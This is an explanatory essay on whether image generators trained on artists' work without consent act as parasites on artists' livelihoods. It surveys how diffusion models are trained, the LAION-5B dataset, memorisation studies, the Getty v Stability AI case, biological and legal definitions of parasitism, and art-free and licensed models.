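# Training Image Generators on Artists' Work Without Consent: Parasitism and the Evidence on Livelihoods

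## How image generators use artists' work and how artists earn

An image generator is a computer model that makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. A user types "a fox asleep in a library, watercolour" and gets the picture within seconds. The best-known early systems reached the general public in 2022: DALL-E from the American company OpenAI, Midjourney from the company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion from the British company Stability AI. Their developers built them from very large collections of pictures by photographers, illustrators, designers and amateurs, and asked few of those people first. Some of the same people now compete with generated pictures for paid work. Critics call this parasitism, meaning that one party lives off another and leaves it worse off.

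### How training works

Stable Diffusion and most of its early rivals are diffusion models, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* as "nothing more than image denoisers". A diffusion model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Stable Diffusion has 890 million of them. They start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. Training adjusts the weights by repeating the same few steps an enormous number of times.

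The program takes a picture and its caption, compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers to save memory and computing, and mixes in random noise. The noisy version equals √a × compressed picture + √(1 − a) × noise, where a runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (only noise). The network receives this mixture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. The program calculates the error as the squared difference between the estimate and the noise it added, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that error.

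One picture changes an image generator's weights only slightly. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes a technical primer that both sides in a British lawsuit accepted. According to the primer, the program adds up the adjustments from a batch of pictures, so those from any single picture can be offset by the rest. The weights move consistently when many pictures share a pattern, such as the word "fox" going with pointed ears and a bushy tail.

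To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean image remains. A separate language component turns the prompt into numbers, which guide every step. Other generators, covered in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), predict a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. Both kinds need very large numbers of captioned pictures for training.

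### What the finished model keeps of a picture

Once training ends, the developer can delete the pictures and distribute only the weights. When the stock-photo company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, a central issue was whether the weights still held the pictures in some form. An expert witness, Professor Brox, said that the weights of early Stable Diffusion versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, while the training pictures came from the LAION-5B collection, which takes up about 220 terabytes. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the weights had never stored copies, so the model was not an "infringing copy" under UK law.

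Brox's comparison somewhat favours Stability AI, because the developers trained on only part of LAION-5B. Nasr and colleagues put the training set at 160 million pictures, which still leaves room in the file for only about 21 bytes per picture, enough for a short caption. The ruling is also narrower than it sounds, because Getty had not argued that the weights contained its pictures. Early in the trial, Getty also dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that any infringement had taken place in the UK. Its challenge to the ruling, which Pinsent Masons discusses in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

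Some pictures may be exceptions to the 21-byte average, and Nasr and colleagues searched for them. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they flagged captions that kept producing nearly the same one. They found 109 near-copies, mostly of pictures that appeared at least a hundred times in the training set. Because they chose heavily duplicated pictures, the result gives no rate for ordinary ones, but a separate test on 10,000 unusual pictures found no copies. Google's larger Imagen model produced copies more often, with 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated prompts yielding a memorised picture. Well over half of the Stable Diffusion copies were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others were product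 shots, logos and posters. An illustration that its maker posted once was therefore unlikely to be reproduced whole, at least by the models of 2022.

An image generator can learn a good deal from pictures without storing copies of them. When the same researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable Obama that matched no photograph in the training set. The U.S. Copyright Office cites the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that the patterns in a model can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". Watermarks fall towards the specific end. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge in the Getty case found that version 1 of Stable Diffusion generated watermarks because its training pictures carried them. Illustrators worry most about patterns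 in the middle of that range, such as a palette, a way of drawing faces or a habitual kind of line. A model can learn enough of these to imitate an illustrator's style without storing any of her pictures.

### Where the pictures came from

The best-documented source is LAION-5B, a public dataset from the German non-profit LAION. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they made it. They began with Common Crawl, an archive that has been copying web pages since 2008, and extracted links to pictures with alt-text, the written description that screen-reading software, for example, uses to describe a picture to blind visitors. This gave them about 50 billion pictures. They discarded tiny files and very short captions, then used an OpenAI model called CLIP to score how well each text matched its picture, and dropped the poor matches. That left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32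 billion of them with English text.

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses for pictures, with captions, dimensions and a few automatic scores. Anyone who trains on it downloads the pictures from those addresses. The fields that Schuhmann and colleagues describe include the likelihood of a watermark but not the maker's name or the licence. The team strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Stable Diffusion's developers nevertheless trained a publicly released model on parts of it, including a subset that an automatic scorer had rated attractive. According to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, Midjourney also used LAION-5B. Many commercial developers disclose much less about their sources.

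### What "without consent" covers

Training without consent means training a model on pictures whose makers did not agree to it, whether or not the law required their agreement.

No one contacted most of these artists about the use of their work. Developers often describe what they scrape as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office warns that this does not mean authorised and may mean only that the material is on the internet. The Canadian nature artist Glendon Mellow, whose work was in Stable Diffusion's training data, told the journalist Dhar, in *Colonizing Art*, that datasets had treated artists' work "like a strip mine", without the artists really knowing or consenting.

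Some artists could refuse to have their work used for training, if they knew to. In *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, Ghosh and Fossas (2022) explain that European Union law lets artists attach a notice forbidding commercial training. They offer dataset builders the example of the art-sharing site DeviantArt, which marked every picture on its site as opted out. But artists usually have to opt out themselves, and they first have to learn that the dataset exists, so failing to opt out is not consent. An opt-out also doesn't cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere. It comes too late for a model already trained on the picture, which is why Ghosh and Fossas also want developers to provide tools for removing a picture's influence afterwards.

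Consent is least clear when people have accepted a platform's terms. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that some developers train on material from their own customers and users, and cites Meta and X among its examples. The data scientist Carol Anderson told Dhar that DALL-E's training data included pictures from the stock library Shutterstock, whose contributors had joined to sell licences to human customers. Someone who ticked a box years before image generators existed did give formal permission, but whether that amounts to agreement depends on whether she could have foreseen the use. Most people who signed up before 2022 surely could not have.

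Consent affects whether artists were wronged, but whether they became poorer is a separate question. A company could use a picture without permission and without reducing the artist's income, or it could pay for a licence and still put her out of work.

### General training and fine-tuning

In the general training described so far, a developer uses hundreds of millions of pictures or more to produce a model that can draw almost anything. Fine-tuning continues training the finished model on a small, chosen set of pictures. One published technique, DreamBooth, uses pictures of a single subject, such as the user's own dog, so that the model can place that dog in new scenes. The same approach works with one illustrator's portfolio and produces a model specialised in that illustrator's style. The person doing the fine-tuning doesn't need any connection to the company that built the original model.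 In 2022, the American illustrator Hollie Mengert found that a stranger had fine-tuned a model on her drawings.

Each picture has far more influence in fine-tuning than in the original training, because the new training material is only a few dozen drawings. Researchers have recovered training pictures from fine-tuned models shared online, using a method described in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024).

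Imitating an artist does not always require fine-tuning. If captions in the general training set paired her name with enough of her pictures, typing the name into a prompt can be enough. Ghosh and Fossas reproduce a long list of artists whom one Stable Diffusion user had mimicked, and Dhar found an app offering 1,500 names to choose from. Well-known artists are easier to imitate this way than obscure ones because more captions mention them. An obscure illustrator's pictures may have slightly improved the general model without enabling it to produce anything her clients would recognise as hers.

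### How illustrators earn

Few illustrators live on one kind of income, and some kinds are much more vulnerable to substitution than others. Substitution happens when a buyer uses a generated picture instead of one an artist would have been paid for.

Commissions are pictures made to order for a fee, such as a magazine illustration, a book cover, a small firm's mascot or a portrait of a game character for a private customer. If the client would accept any competent picture that fits the description, a generator can do the job cheaply. Ghosh and Fossas recorded a price of $15 for 115 requests to DALL-E in 2022, about 13 cents each. A generator is less able to replace an artist when the client is paying for a particular artist's name, or for someone to work out what the client wants over several rounds of sketches.

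Stock licences look like the income most exposed to image generators. Artists upload finished pictures to a library and receive a share of what customers pay to use them. Buyers seldom know or care who made a picture, and they search for it by typing a description, as they would with a generator. Dhar reported in 2023 that generated images were already being used in place of stock photographs, and that Shutterstock planned to offer DALL-E alongside its own collection.

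Artists sell subscriptions through sites such as Patreon, where followers pay a few dollars a month for sketches, tutorials or early access to new work. Much of what they pay for is a connection with a person, which a generated picture does not provide. Image generators threaten this income indirectly, because artists have to be seen to gain subscribers, and generated pictures compete with their work for space in the same feeds.

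Some artists hold salaried jobs at game and animation studios, advertising agencies and publishing houses. Substitution there shows up as smaller teams or unfilled junior posts. Ghosh and Fossas predicted in 2022 that companies would hire fewer graphic designers, citing automated advertisements at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, but they had no employment figures to support this.

Image generators threaten sales of originals least, because someone who buys a painting wants a physical object made by a particular artist. Sales of cheap prints and posters are more vulnerable, since their buyers may only want something pleasant for the wall.

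Many generated pictures don't replace paid work. A parent who generates a picture of a dragon for a birthday invitation would probably never have hired an illustrator, so the number of generated pictures doesn't measure artists' lost income.

The accusation is that companies took artists' pictures without their agreement to build products that could not exist without those pictures, and that these products now serve customers who would otherwise have paid the artists. On this view, the companies prosper at the expense of the people they depend on. Testing this requires defining parasitism and establishing whether the models do depend on artists' work. It also requires deciding what would count as evidence of lost income, then reviewing what studies of commissions, image sales, attention and employment have found. Any loss has to be traced either to the training or to competition that would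 have arrived anyway, and weighed against whatever artists get back. Objections to the word itself can be judged fairly only after that.

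## What would have to be true for the relationship to be parasitic

### Who makes the accusation

The American music historian Ted Gioia made one of the broadest versions of the accusation in *Are We Now Living in a Parasite Culture?*, published in his newsletter, The Honest Broker. He borrows the idea of a parasite strategy from his past work as a strategy consultant. The parasite lets others pay to develop a market, then steps in late, often at the point of sale, and collects the reward for an opportunity it did nothing to create. Gioia sees this in Facebook, Google, Spotify and TikTok, which by his account make almost nothing themselves and live off what users, newspapers and musicians make. He thinks AI companies have gone further, and calls their training "the largest parasitical theft of intellectual property in history". He also fears that they could outlive their hosts, because a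 company that can generate its own culture no longer needs the people it learned from.

Some of Gioia's examples show that creators were poorly paid, but not necessarily that they lost anything. He mentions a woman who received $1.85 over five months for TikTok videos that drew 11 million views. TikTok gained far more than she did, but she may still have been no worse off than if she had never posted. To call TikTok her parasite in the strict sense, Gioia would have to show that posting harmed her more than it benefited her.

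The Swedish game developer Freya Holmér made a video essay called *Generative AI is a Parasitic Cancer*. According to Gorilla Sun's *Gorilla Newsletter 90*, her main target is AI-written web pages. She searched for information about a file format and found that almost all the top results were in some form AI-generated. In a forum thread started by Sheldan about what appears to be the same video, one commenter asked an AI to explain the title. The AI answered that generative AI relies on human creativity for training data while eroding that creativity and offering nothing in return. This is weak evidence of Holmér's own wording, but it contains the two claims that matter most for image generators, dependence and damage. Her search example mainly shows damage to readers, who waste time on bad pages. Illustrators' complaints about lost work need separate evidence.

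The philosophers Revankar and Pai Vernekar (2025), in *Evolving Creativity Dynamics and Rethinking Art in the Era of Generative AI*, use "creative parasitism" for AI systems that extract value from artists' work "without providing proper recognition or fair compensation". By this definition, parasitism depends on credit and payment, whether or not the artist loses anything. A company that scraped a million pictures without credit or payment would be a parasite even if no artist lost a commission, while one that credited its artists, paid them a fair fee and then took half their customers would not. A biologist would classify both cases the other way round, because biological parasitism is defined by harm to the host.

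### The biological meaning

Biologists call any close and lasting association between different organisms a symbiosis, whether it helps or harms them. They classify these associations by their effect on each partner's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. As *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* sets out, both partners gain in mutualism, while in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected. In parasitism, one gains and the other loses.

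In an article on ScienceAlert, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks use the head louse as their example of a parasite. Lice eat only human blood, survive only briefly away from a scalp, and make people itch. The louse depends on people, benefits from them, and leaves them worse off.

*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, a study of a virus that infects gut bacteria, starts from the point that a symbiotic relationship may both help and harm the host. A partner is a parasite if it harms the host more than it helps, and a mutualist if it helps more than it harms. This definition suits image generators best because some artists benefit from them. An illustrator may use a generator to try out compositions before she starts drawing, and that counts in its favour even if she also loses clients to it.

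Biologists don't all define parasitism this way. The review *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* found the standard textbook definitions "highly inconsistent or contradictory", although almost all authors agree that parasites harm their hosts by feeding on them. Some definitions are stricter than the net-cost version. *Activity of Apo-Lactoferrin on Pathogenic Protozoa*, for example, describes a one-way relationship in which the parasite gives nothing in return. Under that definition, developers who gave illustrators even one useful feature would not be parasites, however much work illustrators had lost.

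*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* uses a looser definition, in which a parasite takes "information and matter" from its host without making a positive contribution to the host's fitness. It covers developers taking information from pictures, but it doesn't require harm. A developer whose scraping left every artist as well off as before would count as a parasite, so the definition doesn't separate parasitism from commensalism. The net-cost definition does, and evidence could disprove an accusation based on it.

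The same relationship can also change over time. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* describes mutualism, commensalism and parasitism as a continuum, and where a partnership falls can shift with the environment, the partners' stage of development or the host's genes. Something similar is plausible for artists and image generators. A generator could have been harmless to most artists in 2022, when its pictures were often clumsy, and harmful a few years later. It could also cost stock illustrators much of their income while portrait painters notice no change. Any verdict therefore has to specify the period and the group of artists it covers.

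Fitness also needs translating, since in biology it refers to reproductive success, which is not at issue here. The natural substitute is livelihood, meaning what artists earn from their work, how many hours it takes them, and whether they can keep doing it. Someone who cared more about artistic reputation than income could choose a different measure and might reach a different answer.

### Free-riders and parasites in philosophy and French law

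The philosopher David Gauthier drew a related distinction in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A free-rider enjoys a benefit without paying for it, while a parasite shifts some or all of the cost of a benefit onto somebody else. A shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that others paid for is a free-rider, because his use of it adds nothing to their costs. A factory owner who saves money by venting fumes over the neighbouring houses is a parasite, because the fumes dirty the neighbours' washing and damage their lungs.

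By this standard, a developer who trains on pictures from the web is at least a free-rider. An illustrator spends the same hours on a drawing whether or not a program later downloads it. The developer is a parasite only if the training leaves her worse off, for example because she loses a regular client.

Artists had already borne the expense of making their drawings, usually for a client or for their own reasons, before the developer used them. This weakens the objection that the developer shifted a cost onto artists by relying on drawings they had paid to make. Artists may instead have lost the licence fee that the developer would have paid if it had asked permission. That is a loss only compared with a world in which developers do pay, and it is usually smaller and harder to estimate than a lost commission.

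Parasitism is also a civil wrong in French law. In June 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, defined economic parasitism as placing oneself in another's wake to profit unduly from their efforts, know-how, reputation or investments. The case concerned a snorkelling mask that the sports retailer Decathlon accused its competitor Intersport of imitating. A claimant has to identify an "individualised economic value" and show that the defendant meant to follow in its wake.

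Most artists would find it hard to meet the demand for an individualised value. An illustrator with a recognisable style and a record of sales could identify something specific that a fine-tuned model exploits, but someone who contributed twelve of the hundreds of millions of pictures in a general training set would have much less to point to. Large rights-holders are better placed to try. In March 2025, associations of French publishers and authors sued Meta in Paris over the use of books to train its language models, alleging economic parasitism as well as copyright infringement. A ruling in their favour on parasitism would mean that Meta had profited unfairly from other people's investment, but it would not in itself show that authors earn less than they otherwise would have.

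### Smartphones as a test case

Brown and Brooks have applied the biological definition to smartphones in detail, in a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. Some philosophers had already suggested that a phone is an extension of its owner's mind, much like a notebook. Brown and Brooks think the relationship began as a mutualism, because phones helped people find their way and stay in touch. It changed as phones became close to indispensable and the most popular apps came to serve app makers and advertisers better than users. The apps keep people scrolling and use the resulting data to hold their attention better. The harms they list are lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

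They do not treat the device as the real beneficiary. In a passage quoted by Downes (2025), they attribute what a phone does partly to what its maker and the app companies want. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown suggests that phone users stop and ask, "who is benefitting here?"

The question is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the relationship is parasitic, because a company can benefit more than its customer while the customer still benefits overall. Brown herself stresses how much phones help people with disabilities and people with diabetes. To show that phones are parasites in the net-cost sense, she and Brooks would need to weigh those gains against lost sleep and the other harms, but their popular account lists both without weighing them. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown claims only that the relationship resembles that of a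 parasite and its host some of the time.

Brown and Brooks's account of how hosts defend themselves applies well to artists. On the Great Barrier Reef, a small fish called the bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by biting its client, and the client may chase it away or stop visiting. Brown and Brooks call this policing. It requires the host to be able to detect the exploitation and respond, typically by withdrawing whatever the other party wants.

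Artists have trouble both detecting the use of their work and avoiding it. Because datasets such as LAION-5B omit makers' names, an illustrator may never learn that a model was trained on her work. If she does find out, she can stop posting pictures, but that also hides her from clients and subscribers. Like an opt-out, it does nothing about models that have already finished training. The larger fish, by contrast, can tell which wrasse bit it and swim to another.

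Brown and Brooks doubt that individuals can win this kind of contest with technology companies, and they favour collective limits such as Australia's under-age social media ban. That argument is at least as strong for artists, but phones and image generators differ in who benefits. A phone's owner is both the supposed host and the person who enjoys the maps and messages, so a better phone could restore the mutualism. Most people who benefit from image generators are not the artists whose pictures trained them, so making a generator more useful to its customers may do nothing for those artists, or may take more work away from them.

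### Measuring parasitism as a flow of information

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) tried to make the accusation measurable for chatbots. It simulated a user, a machine and the user's surroundings as a game played in rounds. The user has either good or limited knowledge of a task, the machine runs on either a strong or a weak model, and the surroundings are either complex or simple. In each round the user chooses a prompt, the machine replies, and these states may change, with probabilities set by adjustable weights. The simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts bring the greatest reward. The results are averages over 50 runs.

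They then calculated three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, which adds up over all the possible states, with p as the probability of each. A user who is equally likely to be in either state has an entropy of one bit, and a user who is always in the same state has an entropy of zero. Mutual information measures how much one party's state reveals about the other's:

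I(S;M) = Σ p(s,m) log [ p(s,m) / (p(s) p(m)) ]

Here s is the user's state and m is the machine's. If the two are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the result is 0. Transfer entropy adds a direction by measuring how much one party's past helps predict the other's next state, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own past.

In one set of runs, the machine's entropy fell while the user's stayed high. Mutual information peaked early, then dropped as the machine settled into a routine and stopped tracking the user. Transfer entropy ran mainly from the user to the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold concluded that the machine was feeding on information from a user who learned almost nothing in return, and called its behaviour parasitic.

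The result depends a good deal on the settings. For these runs the researchers chose weights under which the machine barely influenced the user, so it is unsurprising that little information flowed from machine to user. They also say they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data. The model provides a way to describe a parasitic chatbot, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT is one.

Even a well-calibrated version would leave the question about artists open, because information flow doesn't measure loss. An illustrator still has the same drawing after a developer copies it, whereas a louse's host has less blood after the louse feeds. Hu-Bolz and Stovold's measurements don't show the user losing anything in the supposedly parasitic runs. If the machine gains and the user is unaffected, the relationship would be commensalism by the biological definition. Elsewhere in the paper, they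 do describe a loss to a user who relies on the machine for too long and then finds it harder to work without it, but the direction of the information flow doesn't capture that loss.

The amount of information a model takes from an artist's work can also be unrelated to the income she loses. A painter might have ten thousand pictures in a training set and lose no money because her collectors want the canvases, while a new illustrator with no pictures in it might lose every small commission she had hoped to live on. A study of information flow would classify the painter as heavily exploited and miss the illustrator's loss.

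### A working test

Taken together, these definitions suggest a test with three conditions. An image generator's relationship with artists is parasitic if:

1. the generator depends on artists' work;
2. its makers or its users gain from it;
3. artists end up worse off than they would have been in a stated comparison world, after counting everything they get back.

The comparison world is the situation against which someone measures the loss, and the result can depend heavily on which one they choose.

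Suppose, as an example of the third condition, that an illustrator loses $6,000 of commissions in a year to generated pictures. She also sketches faster with a generator, which frees time for $1,500 of extra work, and a stock library pays her $100 for the use of her pictures in training. Her net loss is $4,400, so the condition holds. If the faster sketching had brought her $7,000 of extra work instead, she would have ended the year $1,100 ahead, and the relationship would be mutualism despite the lost commissions.

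The second condition, that someone gains, is the easiest to meet. Even if a company loses money on an image generator for years, a small firm that gets its mascot for a few cents still gains. If nobody gained, the harm to artists might be a nuisance, but it would not be parasitism. In practice the argument is about dependence and net loss, and the table shows what happens when one of these fails.

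| Does the generator depend on artists' work? | Do its makers or users gain? | How do artists fare against the comparison world? | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Worse off | Parasitism |
| No | Yes | Worse off | Competition |
| Yes | Yes | No better or worse off | Commensalism |
| Yes | Yes | Better off | Mutualism |

"Competition" has its ordinary commercial meaning here. Suppose a developer trained an image generator only on photographs by its own staff and old paintings in the public domain. The generator might take just as many commissions from living illustrators, but this would be competition rather than parasitism, because the generator would not depend on their work. Coach drivers likewise had good reason to complain when railways took their business, but the railways did not depend on their labour.

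The test has a weakness that is easy to miss in the louse example. A louse harms its host by feeding, so the taking and the harm are the same act. A developer takes pictures and its customers later stop hiring illustrators, but either could happen without the other. All three conditions could therefore hold even if the taking had little to do with the loss, for instance if a model trained on licensed pictures would have won the same customers. Whether that still counts as parasitism depends on what buyers would have used instead, which the comparison world has to specify.

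### Which party is the parasite, and which the host

The model itself is a poor candidate for the parasite because, unlike a louse, a file of weights has no life to sustain, and it has no use for money. Like the phone in Brown and Brooks's argument, it is the means by which someone else benefits.

The company that trains the model is the most natural candidate for the parasite, because it both takes the pictures and sells the service. Its customers may gain more than it does, especially if it charges less than it spends, but most of them have taken nothing directly from any artist and are more like people who buy cheap goods without knowing where they came from. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a single illustrator's portfolio and then sells pictures in her style also takes the work and sells the results. If the illustrator loses clients because of this, it is the clearest case of a parasite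 with a single, identifiable host.

In general training it is harder to say who the host is. No developer depends on one particular illustrator, since one picture hardly changes the weights and removing it would make no visible difference. But developers could still depend on illustrators as a group, just as a louse can do without any particular head as long as there are enough others. Any dependence should therefore be assessed across the whole population of artists.

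Losses, by contrast, fall on individuals, and a total can conceal them. Suppose that a profession has 1,000 members, and image generators cost 900 of them $1,000 each but bring the other 100 an extra $12,000 each, perhaps because they are quick to sell a new service. The profession gains $300,000 in total, which looks like mutualism, even though nine out of ten members are poorer. Biologists face the same difficulty, and the review of definitions mentioned earlier considers how parasitism can have opposite effects at different levels of organisation. For artists, a fair answer has to include both the total and how many people lost.

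Some critics see art itself as the host. Revankar and Pai Vernekar worry that generators favour safe, statistically typical pictures and could lead to "aesthetic stagnation and cultural monotony". That could happen without any illustrator losing money, if clients kept paying people to make increasingly similar work. Culture might also become richer and stranger while many illustrators had to find other jobs. Evidence about incomes therefore cannot settle whether generators harm art, and a claim about livelihoods has to treat people who earn a living as the host.

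### Where consent fits

Consent is not one of the biological conditions for parasitism. People do not consent to either lice or gut bacteria, but lice are parasites because they benefit while harming their host, whereas gut bacteria help with digestion and immunity.

The working test also leaves out consent, so it can show whether artists became poorer but not whether anyone wronged them. If a developer scraped an illustrator's pictures against her express wishes, some would call it theft. She could object without having lost any clients, because her complaint would rest on her right to decide what happens to her drawings.

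## Checking whether the models depend on artists' work

Developers trained Stable Diffusion and its rivals on artists' pictures, but that does not show how much the generators depend on them, because other pictures might have worked just as well. The claim that generators depend on artists could mean that they need human art of some kind, art whose makers never agreed to the training, or the work of a particular artist. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

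### Generators trained without art

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) filtered art out of a training set and tested what a generator trained on the rest could do. They started with SA-1B, a large collection of photographs, and deleted pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "logo". They then used CLIP, the program LAION had used to match pictures with text, to delete pictures that matched those words. About 9.1 million photographs remained. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of them and found 71 that showed some artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, compared with 315 before filtering. The team estimates that about a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

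They called the resulting generator Blank Canvas Diffusion. They also replaced the component that reads the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as words and so may already connect "Van Gogh" with swirling brushwork. Blank Canvas Diffusion uses BERT, a language model that learned only from text.

Next, the researchers taught the generator styles. They picked 17 painters from the online collection WikiArt and between 9 and 50 paintings by each, 22 on average. For each painter they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the finished network, to reduce this error:

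error = style error + 50 × content error

The style error is the usual denoising error, measured on the paintings. The content error measures how far the adapted network has drifted from the original when the prompt doesn't ask for the style. Training to reduce it keeps the adapter from applying Matisse's style to every picture. When the researchers dropped the content error, the score for similarity to the painter's style fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

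Forty-two people then looked at three paintings by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the style. They preferred the adapted art-free model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 76% of the time when Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. This comparison favours the art-free model, which had just trained on hand-picked paintings by that artist. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion an adapter too, the two models performed about equally well at restyling existing pictures. Stable Diffusion did better when combined with StyleAligned, a technique that copies a style from a reference picture without further training. Participants chose the art-free model over that combination only 31.5% of the time, so training on art still helped.

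The experiment shows that a generator can learn to imitate a painter without first training on millions of paintings, but not that it can imitate one without any art, because it learned each style from a few dozen of the painter's own pictures. Without an adapter trained on his paintings, Blank Canvas Diffusion could not paint like Van Gogh, even when the researchers searched for an input code that would make it produce his style.

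This weakens the hope that consent in general training will protect individual styles. With the painter Alan Kenny's permission, the team trained an adapter on 11 of his works. He found the compositions weak but recognised himself in the pictures, and said that people who knew his work would too. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time". A stranger can do much the same without permission, as happened to the illustrator Hollie Mengert.

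The study has other limits. Its benchmark was a model from 2022, and the participants judged style, not whether a client would have paid for the picture. Blank Canvas Diffusion also scored clearly worse than Stable Diffusion on a standard set of everyday photographs. The "art-free" model was still trained on artists' work, since photographers took the 9.1 million pictures in its training set.

A Japanese project to build an image generator for animation found a similar gap. *oboro* (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on about 10 million Flickr photographs that the team judged free of copyright problems. The model had trouble with human figures and could not produce fantasy scenes or certain illustration styles. A second version, trained on illustrations with verified licences, produced better characters.

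A network can learn to make painterly pictures without training on any paintings. In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) used only their own photographs to train a network to turn photographs into brushstrokes. The network had a limited number of strokes, and a second network had to reconstruct the photograph from the painting, so the strokes had to capture what mattered in the scene. The method was a proof of concept that works from a photograph instead of a written description, and Abrahamsen and Yao did not claim that it could compete with a human artist's judgement.

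### Licensed models

Licensed models are trained only on pictures that are in the public domain or used with permission. They still depend on the people who made those pictures, but they can show whether developers needed to use pictures without permission.

The best-documented example is CommonCanvas, which Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained on about 70 million Flickr pictures. The owners had published them under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on conditions such as crediting its maker. The researchers left out pictures whose licences forbade adaptation. Many of the owners had chosen their licences about a decade earlier, before image generators reached the public.

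People compared pictures that CommonCanvas and Stable Diffusion 2 made from the same prompts. They chose the two smaller versions of CommonCanvas 37% and 38% of the time. There was no statistically significant difference in preference between the largest version and Stable Diffusion 2, but the largest version's network is about three times the size, which may account for some of its success. CommonCanvas was also weaker on faces, general photography and paintings.

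Gokaslan and colleagues also tested how many pictures a generator needs. They trained copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of LAION's pictures. Automatic quality scores were about as good with 10 million pictures as with 1.1 billion, and dropped only at 1 million. They suspect that Stable Diffusion 2 is too small to benefit from more pictures, so larger recent models may need more than 10 million.

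Several companies sell models trained on licensed pictures. Adobe launched Firefly in 2023, trained mainly on its own stock library. Bria (2026) reports training its FIBO model, released in October 2025, on 479 million pictures licensed through commercial agreements. According to PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025), Bria claimed that an earlier model performed comparably to Flux, a leading generator from Black Forest Labs. When Bria launched FIBO 1.5 in August 2026, it published a blind comparison of 247 pairs of pictures, but this was against the previous FIBO, not a competitor's model.

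The licensed models are not among the current leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks generators by people's blind votes, and its top seven, which include models from September 2026, come from OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Adobe now offers Google's and OpenAI's models alongside Firefly, which suggests that some of its customers want something Firefly doesn't provide. But the leading companies may also have spent far more on computing and staff, so the ranking cannot show how much of their lead comes from their training pictures. A proper test would compare two large models that differ only in whether their training pictures were licensed. CommonCanvas is the closest to such a test, and it matches a model from 2022.

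### Disputes over how clean the data are

Some licensed models depend indirectly on pictures taken without consent. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Firefly was trained partly on pictures made by rival generators such as Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these pictures to Adobe's stock library, and they made up about 5% of the training set, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. Adobe says in *Creative generative AI* that it trains only on content it has permission or rights to use. That may be accurate, but Midjourney was itself trained on scraped pictures. In Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet said the practice undermined the idea that Firefly differs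 from its competitors.

Ready-made components raise the same problem. BLIP-2, the program that wrote CommonCanvas's captions, was trained on an earlier LAION dataset. Gokaslan and colleagues argue that BLIP-2 passed on only short descriptions, so a picture of Snoopy became "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". The Japanese model reuses Flux's image encoder, which compresses pictures before training, and Flux's developer does not disclose what it trained on. Bria says it does not know what data the makers of its third-party components used.

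An open licence on a dataset can also mislead. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents 103.8 million captioned pictures under a permissive licence, but about two-thirds come from web scrapes such as LAION. The team blocked known stock-photo sites and removed pictures that seemed to have watermarks, but warns that these filters do not amount to legal clearance. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) describes a cleaner dataset from the company Spawning, containing only pictures that are in the public domain or whose makers waived their rights. It has 12.4 million pictures, about an eighth as many as *MONET*.

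A photographer can license her picture of a toy but not the character it depicts, so a licensed photograph can still contain someone else's creation. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by CommonCanvas. The model most likely learned these characters from photographs of toys, costumes and posters.

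### The value of one artist's pictures

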